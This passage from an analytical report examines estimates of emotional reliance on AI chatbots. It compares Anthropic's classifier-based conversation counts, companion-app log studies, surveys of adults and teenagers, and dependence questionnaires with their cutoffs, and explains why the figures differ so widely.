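To validate the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales, making 350 labels. Opus 4.5 gave the same level in 74% of cases and came within one level in 96%. Within one level is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, especially when the lower levels contain far more conversations than the higher ones. About 10,000 conversations in the main sample were rated as showing mild reliance. If Opus had wrongly rated another 1,000 mild conversations as moderate, they would make up nearly a third of the moderate group.

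The 50 conversations were in English, and users had rated them with a thumbs up or down. The researchers included many severe ones, since a random 50 would probably have contained none. The sample helps to test whether the model recognises severe cases, but it can't show how often the model wrongly flags ordinary chats as severe. An error that occurs once in a thousand conversations would usually not appear in a sample of 50.

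The scale for treating Claude as an authority was supposed to exclude users who placed themselves above it, but the model wrongly flagged some of them. One severe group on that scale contained 15 to 20 cases in which lines like "Problem solved, my master" appeared inside computer code or Claude's replies. Similar mistakes may have affected the attachment and reliance scales, although the model matched the human labels exactly more often on those scales than on most.

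The initial screen probably caused less error. On 5,000 user-rated chats, it discarded 9% of those that the full classifier rated moderate or severe for attachment, reliance, vulnerability or treating the AI as an authority. If it lost the same share of reliance cases in the main sample, the count of 3,850 conversations should have been about 4,230. The loss could be larger, because the screen removed 93% of the main sample but only 78% of the user-rated chats.

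#### Conversations are not people

One conversation in 2,500 works out to about 600 severe cases in the sample, which could have come from 600 people or far fewer. To convert that rate into a share of users, researchers would need to know how many conversations a typical user has and how many severe ones an affected user has.

Sharma and colleagues' 0.04% is a share of conversations, and the share of users affected could be higher or lower. If the typical user has five conversations a week and each affected person has just one severe conversation, affected people make up 0.2% of users. If each has ten severe conversations, they make up 0.02%. Sharma and colleagues didn't publish the number of conversations per user or the number of severe conversations per affected person, so their figure is compatible with both results.

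Anthropic can evidently tell when conversations come from the same user. Its later study of personal guidance began with a million conversations, and about 639,000 remained when the company counted unique users, according to Analytics Vidhya's *How People are Figuring Out Life With Claude*. Anthropic could therefore also count the people who have severe conversations, though this would reduce their privacy somewhat.

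#### A rise over time

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 chats that users had rated. The share of chats with moderate or severe signs on at least one of four scales, which include attachment and reliance, rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025.

New Claude models came out at about that time, but the increase took several months, and the researchers don't attribute it to any one cause. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The mix of rated chats may also have changed. As the models improved, users had fewer basic failures to complain about, so personal conversations would have made up a larger share of the feedback even if they hadn't become more common overall.

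### Logs from companion apps

The percentages are far higher on companion apps. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed chats donated by adult users of Character.AI and Replika. Five annotators searched the transcripts for 14 behaviours that might indicate emotional overreliance, which the paper defines as reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy. At least one of these behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, and signs of harm appeared in 10.5% (12 out of 114).

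The 63.2% is the share of conversations in which at least one of the behaviours appeared at least once, not the share of companion-app users who are overreliant. Only 9.8% of the users' turns contained any of the behaviours. Longer transcripts also gave a behaviour more chances to appear. Many of the histories were too short to establish a habit. Among the 63 participants whose files had usable timestamps, the median history covered a tenth of a day, though a few very long ones raised the average to 92 days.

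The sample is also small and selective. Of the 303 participants in the original survey, 167 agreed to donate their chats. After Nguyen and colleagues removed people who had sent only screenshots, along with transcripts that were entirely role-play, 110 users remained. People who are ashamed of how much they use a companion may have refused to donate, while devoted users may have been more eager to, so it's hard to say which way the sample is biased.

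The study's more useful result for measurement is that freely available language models satisfactorily detected 12 of these 14 behaviours in at least one configuration. This test is generous because it counts only the best result for each behaviour, and Nguyen and colleagues are unsure how well the results would carry over for behaviours that only a few users showed. Still, researchers could use such models to screen much larger collections of donated chats without sending the chats to an AI company.

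### Is 2% of ChatGPT use personal, or 15%?

Companies also publish figures on what people discuss with chatbots, which readers can easily mistake for figures on reliance. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji and colleagues, put relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of ChatGPT messages. On 29 November 2026, the New York Times reported that, according to an internal OpenAI document, users seek life advice in about 15% of conversations, and nearly half of those conversations concern relationships and other interpersonal problems. An employee gave the newspaper the document, which OpenAI had not released (Faisal, 2026, *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*).

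Some of the eightfold gap may reflect real growth. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that work fell from 51.6% of ChatGPT messages in July 2024 to 32.2% in September 2026, so other uses now make up a larger share. But the two estimates that form the gap would differ even if people's habits had stayed the same.

Chatterji and colleagues counted messages, while the internal document counts conversations. Suppose 15% of conversations are about life advice and are as long as any others. Suppose also that one in eight of their messages is about relationships or personal reflection, and the rest are practical details and follow-up questions. Those relationship and reflection messages would then make up only 1.9% of all messages.

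The categories differ too. OpenAI still classifies a million messages a month with the instructions from the 2025 study. Rijo explains that each message gets exactly one of 23 labels. When Nadia asks for help with the apology to her sister, the classifier might label her message "personal writing or communication", which is in the Writing category. If she asks how to sleep better after an argument, her message might go under practical guidance, with other questions about health. Someone sorting whole conversations could reasonably call both life advice.

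The monthly data also leave out people who have deleted their accounts or refused to let OpenAI train on their chats. Someone who confides in ChatGPT has more reason than most to refuse, so the data may understate personal use.

Anthropic's figures vary in a similar way. Its 2025 study of support, advice and companionship, by McCain and colleagues, classified 2.9% of Claude conversations as affective, a category that covered interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship and romantic or sexual role-play. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that in roughly 6% of conversations, people wanted a view on what to do next, including about careers, money and legal matters. Because the two studies counted different kinds of conversation, their figures don't show that emotional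 use doubled.

All four figures describe topics, so at most they measure emotional use, not reliance. The New York Times article followed a hedge-fund worker, Kyle, who asks ChatGPT and Claude to polish his dating profile and interpret messages from the people he meets. His chats are clearly requests for life advice, but they don't show whether he would be distressed without the chatbots. Someone who asks for advice once a year also adds to the 15%.

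### Correcting for the classifier's errors

If a company knew how often its classifier was wrong, it could correct its estimate. Some of the flagged users are true cases that the classifier detected, and the rest are false alarms, so

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

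If the classifier flags 1,500 of a million users, the measured rate is 0.15%. If its specificity is 99.95%, it wrongly flags 0.05% of the non-cases, or about 500 people, which leaves about 1,000 correct flags. If its sensitivity is 60%, those 1,000 are 60% of the true cases, so there are about 1,670 true cases and the true rate is about 0.17%.

OpenAI has not published its classifier's sensitivity or specificity, so the inputs in this table are illustrative. In every row, the classifier flags 0.15% of users.

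| Sensitivity | Specificity | True share | Share of flags that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 99.95% | 0.17% | 67% |
| 60% | 99.9% | 0.08% | 33% |
| 60% | 99.85% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 99.99% | 0.47% | 93% |

In the first three rows, a drop in specificity of a tenth of a percentage point lowers the estimate from 0.17% to zero. Specificity can't be much below 99.85%, because false alarms alone would then exceed the 0.15% that OpenAI reported. In the last row, the classifier raises few false alarms but misses most of the true cases, so the real share is three times the published one. For ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, the table's estimates range from zero to about 3.7 million people.

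Narrowing this range would take a lot of labelling. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.05%, a company would need to check about 6,000 randomly chosen non-cases and find no false alarms. Sensitivity is even harder to estimate, because a random sample of 10,000 users would contain only about 15 true cases if the real share were 0.15%. The checkers would also have to agree on what a true case is. The clinicians who rated accounts of harm for Morrin and colleagues reached only moderate agreement about addiction, even though the accounts were detailed.

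Screening conversations first makes false alarms less of a problem. Without a screen, Sharma and colleagues' 600 severe cases of reliance could all have been errors if Opus had wrongly flagged four conversations in 10,000. But Opus rated only the 110,233 conversations that passed the screen, so for all 600 to be errors, it would have had to wrongly flag more than 50 in 10,000. An error rate that high is possible, but a modest validation study could detect it.

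### From one week to a year

Readers may want to know how many people become strongly attached to ChatGPT in the course of a year, and the weekly figure is compatible with very different answers. If the same people show signs every week, the yearly share is also 0.15%. If every week is an independent draw, so that each user has a 0.15% chance each week whatever happened before, the share who show signs at least once in a year is

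1 − (1 − 0.0015)^52 ≈ 7.5%

Both calculations assume that the same people use ChatGPT all year. The true yearly share is probably somewhere between the two results. If a typical spell of attachment lasted ten weeks and nobody had more than one a year, the share would be about 0.9%.

The higher yearly figure would be less worrying than the lower one. If each week's group were drawn independently, an average user would show signs in one week out of 667, or about once every 13 years, and hardly anyone would need the chatbot regularly. A yearly share of 0.15% would mean that the same small group showed signs every week, which is much closer to what emotional reliance means.

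Earlier research gives some reason to expect that OpenAI flags the same users repeatedly. Nguyen and colleagues summarise that research as showing that emotional conversations are uncommon overall but concentrated among a small number of users. OpenAI could largely settle the question by reporting how many of the users flagged in one week are flagged again the next week, and how many are flagged three months later.

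### What the logs leave out

Even a perfect classifier could only use what people type into one product. From her chats, the company would learn about Nadia's missed shifts only if she wrote about them. Another user could spend as many evenings with Claude and have a job, a partner and busy weekends that never come up, and the two users' logs might look the same.

Switching between chatbots can also mislead companies. If Kyle, who uses both ChatGPT and Claude, started using only Claude, his ChatGPT history would look like that of someone who had stopped needing help. A person who left for a companion app after ChatGPT became less affectionate would also look to OpenAI like someone who had recovered.

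People who never put their reliance into words are the hardest to find. Someone might talk to a chatbot about football every night because the flat is too quiet otherwise. Sharma and colleagues instruct the model to rely on what users explicitly say and do, which helps it avoid rating people as reliant when they are only enthusiastic or talkative. But this person would also be rated "none", unless they did something like complain to the chatbot after an evening when it was offline.

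## What do surveys find, and why do they differ so much?

Pollsters can ask about things that never appear in a chat log, such as whether someone who talks to a chatbot about football every night would struggle without it. They can also reach people who switch between chatbots and people who use none. But in recent surveys, the share of young Americans who turn to chatbots for emotional support or companionship ranged from 12% to about 60%, and results for adults in the US and Britain ranged from 10% to 33%.

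Most of this spread comes from differences in the questions. Pollsters who ask similar people about similar things can get close results. But nearly all the questions are about emotional use or attachment rather than reliance. The few that come close to measuring reliance produce percentages so low that careless answers could account for much of them.

### Same people, different wording

The Elon survey shows how much wording matters, because the same 1,000 companion users answered several versions of the same question. When the Imagining the Digital Future Center gave them a list of ways they might have used AI in the past six months, 20% ticked companionship when lonely. But 38% agreed with the statement "I sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone". The statement has no time limit, and survey respondents have some tendency to agree with statements they are shown.

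Questions about friendship produced a similar gap. When the pollsters asked "Do you consider AI to be a friend?", 31% said yes, but 42% agreed that their interactions with AI were "a kind of friendship". The first question also let people answer that it was more complicated than that, and 15% did.

Elon University's announcement rounds the 31% up to a third, which raises the estimated share of adult internet users who call AI a friend from about 8% to 9%. The looser wording would raise it to 11%. These figures all measure attachment, not reliance.

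Multiplying by 27% also gives the share of adult internet users behind each of the seven qualifying uses:

| Use of AI in the past six months | Share of companion users | Share of adult internet users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entertainment | 66% | 18% |
| Personal advice | 38% | 10% |
| Discussing feelings | 32% | 9% |
| Sharing thoughts and experiences | 29% | 8% |
| Companionship when lonely | 20% | 5% |
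| Role-play | 17% | 5% |
| Romantic chat | 9% | 2% |

Elon's 27% is nearly three times Pew's estimate that one in ten American adults use chatbots for emotional support. But Elon's figures for personal advice (10%) and discussing feelings (9%) are almost the same as Pew's. Some of this agreement may be coincidence, since people can discuss their feelings without wanting support. Still, most of the difference between the surveys disappears when entertainment is excluded.

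Estimates of romantic use are harder to reconcile. Content Engine's *Virtual Valentines?* reports a survey by the Wheatley Institute, a research centre at Brigham Young University, in which nearly one in five adults said they had chatted with an AI romantic partner. That is about eight times Elon's 2.4%. Wheatley's question seems to cover any time in the past, while Elon's covers only the past six months. If that explained the whole gap, about seven people would have tried an AI romance and stopped for every one who had done so in the past six months. That seems a lot for such a new technology, so the samples or the wording probably differ in other ways too.

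### The main surveys

In Britain, the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, surveyed about 2,000 adults for its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study of adults who already used generative AI.

More surveys cover young people than adults. KPRC's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (2026) reports on a study by the research institute RAND, and Silberling's *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (2026) reports on one by Pew. Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns for children's safety online, has published two surveys, *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) on AI companions and *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) on AI in general. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports on a survey of schoolchildren by the JED Foundation,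 a mental health charity.

Two surveys are international. Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, ran one in 11 countries, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026). Gallup ran the other with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. Gault gives the Gallup sample as more than 16,000, but Век's *Исследование* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the exact number as 15,925.

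| Survey | Date | Population | What people reported | Result | Rung |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elon (Imagining the Digital Future Center) | May 2026 | 4,031 US adult internet users | Any of seven uses in six months | 27% | Emotional use |
| Elon, follow-up question | May 2026 | 1,000 companion users | "Do you consider AI to be a friend?" | 31% | Attachment |
| Pew, adults | 2026 | US adults | Using chatbots for emotional support | 10% | Emotional use |
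| AI Security Institute | 2025 | About 2,000 UK adults | Emotional support or social interaction in the past year | 33% | Emotional use |
| Cyberpsychology study (Gawel) | Published November 2026 | Adult users of generative AI | Emotional support, coping advice or other mental health help | Nearly a third | Emotional use |
| Wheatley (Content Engine) | Undated | Adults | Having chatted with an AI romantic partner | Nearly 1 in 5 | Emotional use |
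| Gallup (Gault) | Published November 2026 | 15,925 people aged 15–22 in 16 countries | Having used AI as a companion | 33% | Emotional use |
| Young Life (Crossmap News) | Published September 2026 | Adolescents and young adults in 11 countries | Having an AI companion | More than a third | Emotional use, perhaps attachment |
| RAND (KPRC) | Published June 2026 | Americans aged 12–21 | Using chatbots for mental health advice | 19.2% | Emotional use |
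| Pew, teenagers (Silberling) | Published February 2026 | US teenagers | Using chatbots for emotional support or advice | 12% | Emotional use |
| Common Sense Media, companions | 2025 | US teenagers | Using AI companions for social interaction and relationships | 33% | Emotional use |
| Common Sense Media, all AI | March 2026 | 1,032 AI users aged 9–17 | Having discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | 37% | Emotional use |
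| JED (NPR) | Published October 2026 | 5,500 US schoolchildren aged 9–17 | Using AI for schoolwork and also as a companion or in distress | Nearly two-thirds | Emotional use |

Five of these results are about a third, but the agreement is mostly a coincidence because they describe different groups: British adults over the course of a year, adults who already use generative AI, American teenagers, and young people in two different sets of countries.

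Two other surveys from 2026 don't belong in the table. The American Psychological Association polled psychologists, not the public. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them* (Yam, 2026) draws on a Pew survey of 3,488 adults in June, which covers opinions about people who use chatbots for loneliness, depression or stress. More Americans thought chatbots hurt these people than thought chatbots helped them.

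### How much each difference matters

Estimates depend heavily on how often someone must use AI to be counted. In the AI Security Institute's survey, 33% of British adults had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The press release for Common Sense Media's 2025 survey is titled *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, a figure that includes teenagers who had ever used one. In the survey, 21% used one a few times a week.

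The word "companion" can mean a type of product, a way of using it or a relationship. In the 2025 survey, 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion, but only 33% used one for social interaction and relationships. CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions* breaks this down: 18% used companions for conversation or to practise social skills, 12% for role-play, and 12% for emotional or mental health support. The 12% for emotional or mental health support is one-sixth of the survey's 72% headline figure, but it equals Pew's figure for teenagers who use chatbots for emotional support or advice.

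People with an AI companion usually have human ones too. According to Век, 93% of the young people in Gallup's survey had a close friend they spent time with in person. Since 33% had used AI as a companion and only 7% lacked such a friend, at least 26% had both. Young Life reports that most people with an AI companion found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives, but most people could probably name a relative they'd rather not confide in.

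JED's result is the highest partly because its question covers children who use AI when they are stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. McKenzie Craig, a 17-year-old in Massachusetts, told NPR that when she is overwhelmed with tasks, she asks a chatbot to help her prioritise them. She could reasonably tell JED that she uses AI when overwhelmed and tell Pew that she doesn't use it for emotional support. Arjun Sharda, a 15-year-old in Texas, was so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. That is closer to what most people mean by emotional support, but worrying about one test doesn't show a regular need for it.

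The children in JED's sample were also more likely to have used a chatbot (90%, compared with 67% in Common Sense Media's 2026 survey of the same ages). JED surveyed pupils in schools, and schools that agree to a survey about AI may be the ones where pupils use it most. But higher chatbot use can't explain the whole gap. In the Common Sense survey, 86% of children used some form of AI, and 37% of those had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, which is 32% of all children. Raising that in proportion to JED's higher chatbot use gives about 43%. JED's figure is nearly two-thirds, or about 60% of all children if the two-thirds is a share of only those who had used chatbots.

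The Common Sense result is 37% among children who use AI and only slightly lower, 32%, among all children, because so many children use AI. Counting everyone instead of only users makes a bigger difference for adults. If two-thirds of a country's adults used generative AI, the "nearly a third" of users in Gawel's article would be about a fifth of all adults. The share is also higher among people who need help. Almost half of users in severe psychological distress had turned to AI for help.

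Age matters about as much as wording. In the Elon survey, 36% of people aged 18 to 29 and 38% of those aged 30 to 49 were companion users, but only 14% of those over 65. The survey date also matters, because emotional use is growing quickly. RAND's estimate of 19.2% was up from 13.1% in a similar survey a year earlier, according to The Washington Times (2026). Even a well-designed survey from early 2025 would be a poor guide to 2026.

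Leaving out offline people has little effect in the United States, where about 95% of adults use the internet. If no offline adults use chatbots, Elon's 27% of adult internet users is about 26% of all adults. Online panels also overrepresent people who are comfortable with new software, which is probably a larger problem. Both problems are likely to be worse in poorer countries.

International averages also depend on which countries are in the sample, so Gallup's 33% isn't an estimate for any one country. In Gallup's survey, about 20% of young people in the United States, Canada and Britain used AI daily, compared with almost 40% in Brazil and about 35% in Japan. Attitudes varied even more. Almost half of the Australians with AI companions rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% of the Poles with companions. Some of that gap may come from translation or from national habits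 in using rating scales.

### Questions that come closer to reliance

None of these surveys asked people both whether they regularly needed a chatbot to cope with their feelings and whether they struggled without it. A few questions cover part of this, and the last column below shows the answers as shares of everyone surveyed.

| Answer | Share of those asked | Share of the whole group |
| --- | --- | --- |
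| Would feel a personal loss without AI (agree) | 38% of companion users | 10.3% of adult internet users |
| Would feel a personal loss without AI (strongly agree) | 16% of companion users | 4.3% of adult internet users |
| Would miss talking to AI about personal matters "a lot" | 24% of companion users | 6.5% of adult internet users |
| Would rather talk with AI than with friends or family | 11% of companion users | 3.0% of adult internet users |
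| Would find a month without AI very hard | 4% of AI users aged 9–17 | 3.4% of children aged 9–17 |

Elon's question about personal loss covers any interaction with AI, so someone who would dread going back to writing their own reports could agree. The children's question is broader still, because its definition of AI includes the summaries at the top of search results. In the same survey, 16% of children who used AI for homework said they had trouble starting or finishing it without AI, so a child who finds a month without AI hard may mainly be thinking about homework.

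Some people may prefer talking with AI because they have few people to talk to. Among the least sociable companion users, 23% would rather talk with AI than with people, compared with 4% of the most sociable. These figures don't show whether AI is replacing their friends or whether they already had few. A person who finds their family tiring may also prefer a chatbot without needing it.

Elon's published tables allow a somewhat stricter count. Thirty-six per cent of companion users used chatbots daily, and 30% of those daily users strongly agreed that they would feel a personal loss without AI. That is about 11% of companion users, or 2.9% of adult internet users. This combination of daily use and expected loss is closer to emotional reliance than anything else in the surveys. But the daily use could be for work, and respondents were only predicting how they would feel.

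A fifth of companion users said they had used AI to assess whether their use of AI was healthy or dependent. They make up about 5% of adult internet users, though some of them probably did it just out of curiosity.

### Careless and joking answers

Estimates of around 3% are hard to trust because a few careless respondents can produce them. Suppose that 0.5% of adults rely emotionally on a chatbot, and that 2% of respondents answer without reading the question, half of them ticking "yes". The careless respondents would add 1 percentage point to the result and the attentive ones 0.49 points (98% of 0.5%). The total would be about 1.5%, three times the true rate, and two out of three "yes" answers would be careless. If the true rate were 30%, the same carelessness would raise the result only to 30.4%. The same problem affects surveys of problem gambling and gaming.

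Estimates also differ by chance. If the true rate is 0.5%, a well-run survey of 1,000 people would find about five on average, but it could easily find anywhere from one to ten.

More than 2% of respondents in opt-in panels may give bogus answers. In Pew's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*, Kennedy and colleagues (2020) judged that 4% to 7% of respondents from opt-in sources did so, compared with about 1% in panels that recruited people at random by address. The bogus respondents also tended to answer "yes" whatever the question, so their errors didn't cancel out.

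Opt-in panels seem especially unreliable for young adults. Mercer, Kennedy and Keeter (2024), also at Pew, described an opt-in survey in which 12% of adults under 30 claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. In another opt-in poll, 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% of that age group on Pew's own randomly recruited panel. Since young adults report the most emotional use of chatbots in most surveys, some of the age gap in opt-in polls may not be real.

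A screening question can increase the share of bogus respondents among the people who pass it. Someone ticking boxes at random would probably have qualified for the full Elon survey, since any AI user needed to tick only one of the seven uses. Suppose 5% of the original sample answered this way and all qualified. They would account for 5 percentage points of the 27% counted as companion users, or nearly a fifth of that group. If they then picked at random among the four answers about talking with AI or with people, removing them would lower the share of adult internet users who prefer AI from 3.0% to 1.8%. YouGov may well have caught many of them, so this calculation only illustrates the risk and doesn't correct the survey's results.

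Careless answers can't explain all of the odd results. Even if 7% of Wheatley's respondents had been bogus and all of them had claimed an AI romance, they would account for only about a third of the "nearly one in five" who reported one.

Teenagers sometimes lie on surveys for fun. In Add Health, a large American study of adolescents, researchers compared pupils' answers to a questionnaire at school with later interviews at home. *An Exploratory Study about Inaccuracy and Invalidity in Adolescent Self-Report Surveys* (Fan et al., 2006) found that about one in five of the pupils who had said they were adopted were not, and that almost all of those who had claimed to have an artificial limb did not have one.

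Jokers can also create false links between rare conditions, because a pupil who finds one outrageous answer funny will probably choose others. *Inaccurate Estimation of Disparities Due to Mischievous Responders* (Robinson-Cimpian, 2014) showed that a few such pupils can greatly exaggerate differences between groups. JED found that children who used AI when in distress were more likely to report a history of suicidal thoughts and attempts. Jokers probably explain little of this link, since so many children reported using AI that way. They could explain much more of a link between, say, having an AI girlfriend and self-harm, because few pupils who answer honestly would report either.

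### Concealed answers

Shame can lead surveys to undercount people who rely on chatbots. Nearly two-thirds of the young people in RAND's study who had used chatbots for mental health advice had never told anyone, according to KPRC. Yam reports that more Americans think chatbots hurt lonely or depressed people than help them, so an adult who relies on one has some reason to keep quiet about it.

However, people may tell an anonymous survey what they hide from other people. One respondent to a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center wrote that they discussed suicide with a chatbot but hid it from their family, to spare them worry, and from their therapist, for fear of forced inpatient treatment. Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008) asked university graduates about their academic records and checked the answers against the university's files. The graduates admitted more low grades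 online than to a telephone interviewer, though some still denied them online.

Children may have less reason to believe that a survey is private. According to SSRS's *The Common Sense Media Census* (2026), the polling firm invited children to the 2026 Common Sense survey through parents who belonged to its panel. A 12-year-old who fills in the questionnaire on a parent's laptop may not mention talking to a chatbot every night. The questionnaire for Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (2026) promised teenagers anonymity but encouraged those under 18 to tell a parent they were taking part.

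Whether concealment or carelessness matters more depends on how common the condition is. Suppose that 40% of the people who have it deny it, and that careless respondents again add about 1 percentage point. A true rate of 10% would appear as 6.9%, and a true rate of 0.5% would appear as 1.3%. The two errors cancel at a true rate of about 2.4%. On these assumptions, surveys would understate emotional use, which is common, and would overstate emotional reliance if its true rate is below about 2.4%.

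## Do dependence questionnaires measure dependence?

Psychologists often use a scale rather than a single survey question. A scale is a set of statements that people agree or disagree with, and their answers are combined into a score. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (Yan, 2026) compares ten of these scales, nearly all published since 2024.

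The questionnaires can rank people by how strongly they agree with their statements. But several mix emotional reliance with reliance on AI for work, and nobody has yet shown at what score a person becomes dependent. The share of people a study classifies as dependent therefore varies greatly with the cutoff.

### From statements to a score

*Development and validation of the AI dependence scale for Chinese undergraduates* describes how researchers built the AIDep-22. They started with four kinds of dependence and wrote 26 statements to cover them, adapting the ones about emotion and loss of control from scales for mobile-phone addiction. They then checked whether the statements fitted the concept, tried them on a small group, and tested them on a large sample.

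The final version has 22 statements, each rated from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), so totals run from 22 to 110. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* gives an example of each of the four kinds. "I feel uneasy or insecure without the help of AI" measures emotional dependence, and a statement about trying to cut down without lasting success measures loss of control. The other two are about handing over academic work and asking for answers before thinking. Nadia might agree strongly with the first two and disagree with the others, while a student who uses AI only for essays might do the reverse and could get the same total.

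Researchers use factor analysis to find groups of statements that people tend to answer alike. Exploratory analysis identifies groups in the data, and confirmatory analysis tests whether the expected groups fit. The AIDep-22's four groups fitted acceptably in a later sample, which supports reporting a separate score for each group, although many studies use only the total score.

Researchers also report reliability, usually as Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to different statements go together. If every pair of statements has the same correlation *r*, a scale with *k* statements has

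alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The AIDep-22 had an alpha of 0.93 in that later sample. *Using Machine-Learning and Network Analysis to Investigate the Risk Factors* found an alpha of 0.78 for a five-item scale among 1,258 Chinese students. These figures imply an average correlation between statements of about 0.38 for the longer scale and 0.41 for the shorter one, so the longer scale has a higher alpha only because it has more statements. Alpha can't show what a scale measures, since five ways of asking whether someone enjoys AI would also produce a high alpha.

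### Four scales and their origins

The five-item scale is the AI Dependence Scale, which researchers adapted from a smartphone addiction scale. *AI Dependence and Self-Reported Creativity Among Chinese College Students* quotes one of its statements, "I feel anxious and upset when I cannot use artificial intelligence." Another is about failing to reduce the time spent on AI. Neither mentions comfort or company, so a programmer who uses AI only for work could agree with both.

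A different five-item scale has almost the same name. *When cognitive offloading becomes dependence* used this scale to measure "AI dependence" too, but one of the scale's statements is about being left behind in tasks or projects without AI. That may be a realistic worry in a competitive course.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used two more scales in a four-week trial run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. It measured emotional dependence with a version of the Affective Dependence Scale, which psychologists wrote for relationships between people. The scale covers distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot, so it is the closest of these scales to emotional reliance. But some of its statements don't suit software well. One version includes "When an AI chatbot distances itself from me I feel an unbearable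 emptiness." A chatbot user would have to decide whether "distances itself" means an outage, a refusal or a colder new model.

Fang and colleagues measured problematic use with the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale. Its 11 statements cover preoccupation, loss of control and harm to daily life, including lost sleep and lost interest in other activities. According to *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, the scale's creators tested it on 1,040 Taiwanese adults and found that people with higher scores used ChatGPT more and were more depressed. This scale comes closer to measuring harmful dependence, though the harm could come from compulsive use for work.

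Waseda University's Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale measures attachment with two scores, anxiety and avoidance. According to Digital Watch's *AI companions are becoming emotional lifelines*, people high in anxiety fear that the AI will let them down emotionally, and people high in avoidance are uncomfortable being close to it. Psychologists use the same two dimensions for human relationships, where a typical anxiety item is "I need a lot of reassurance that I am loved by my partner." Someone who dislikes the idea of confiding in a chatbot could score high on avoidance, so a high score on this scale doesn't always indicate a bond. Digital Watch also reports that three in four of the Chinese participants turned to AI for emotional advice, but this figure measures emotional use and doesn't come from either score.

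### Moving the cutoff

Researchers need a cutoff to turn scores into a percentage. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence addiction among university students in China*, surveyed 241 students recruited as frequent AI users. Their scale drew on two internet-addiction tests and ran from 16 to 80. The average score was 38.05, with a standard deviation of 11.53, and the proposed cutoff for risk was 40. A second method, which sorted the students into clusters, put the cutoff at 42.24.

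The table estimates how many students would exceed various cutoffs if the scores followed a bell curve.

| Cutoff | Average answer per statement (1 to 5) | Estimated share above it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 (proposed) | 2.5 | 43% |
| 42.24 (from clusters) | 2.6 | 36% |
| 48 | 3.0 | 19% |
| 56 | 3.5 | 6% |
| 64 | 4.0 | 1% |

The same answers could therefore produce an estimate of 43% or 1%. At the proposed cutoff, a student whose average answer is below the middle of the scale can still count as at risk. The clusters show only where these students' scores divide, so they are no better for identifying illness.

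Fang and colleagues' participants scored much lower. After a week of using ChatGPT, they averaged 1.45 out of 5 for emotional dependence, with a standard deviation of 0.73. Given that mean and standard deviation, at most 18% can have scored 3 or more and at most 8% can have scored 4 or more, whatever the shape of the distribution (Cantelli's inequality). The real shares may have been far smaller.

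Participants averaged 1.20 for problematic use, but the top of that scale is unclear. Fang and colleagues give it as 4 in one place and 5 in another. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* gives the highest possible total as 55, although eleven statements worth at most 4 points each can total only 44. Anyone setting a cutoff halfway up the scale would need to know which maximum is right.

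Some cutoffs fix the result in advance. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, divided 168 young ChatGPT users at the median scores for anxiety and avoidance. This method classes about half of any sample as "anxious", however anxious its members are. The questions were about romantic partners, so the results also don't show how many people were attached to ChatGPT. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* instead used an eight-item scale with no clinical cutoff and treated dependence as a matter of degree. This is more defensible, but it doesn't produce a prevalence figure.

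### People who call themselves dependent

One way to test a scale is to compare its scores with people's own descriptions of themselves. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues did this in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (August 2026). They used the survey platform Prolific and a newsletter for interns to recruit 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Seventy-four of them (26%) agreed, somewhat or strongly, that they were dependent on AI chatbots. The sample wasn't random, so this percentage doesn't give the prevalence among young adults.

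Milton and colleagues then compared these 74 people's answers with everyone else's. They counted a statement as separating the groups only if the difference was large and remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. The table gives the median answers to some of the statements, where 1 is the strongest disagreement.

| Statement | Highest possible answer | Self-described dependent | Others | Separated the groups? |
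| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Becoming fully absorbed when using a chatbot | 4 | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| Always needing chatbots to be available | 5 | 2.5 | 1 | Yes |
| Feeling uneasy, anxious or upset without them | 4 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
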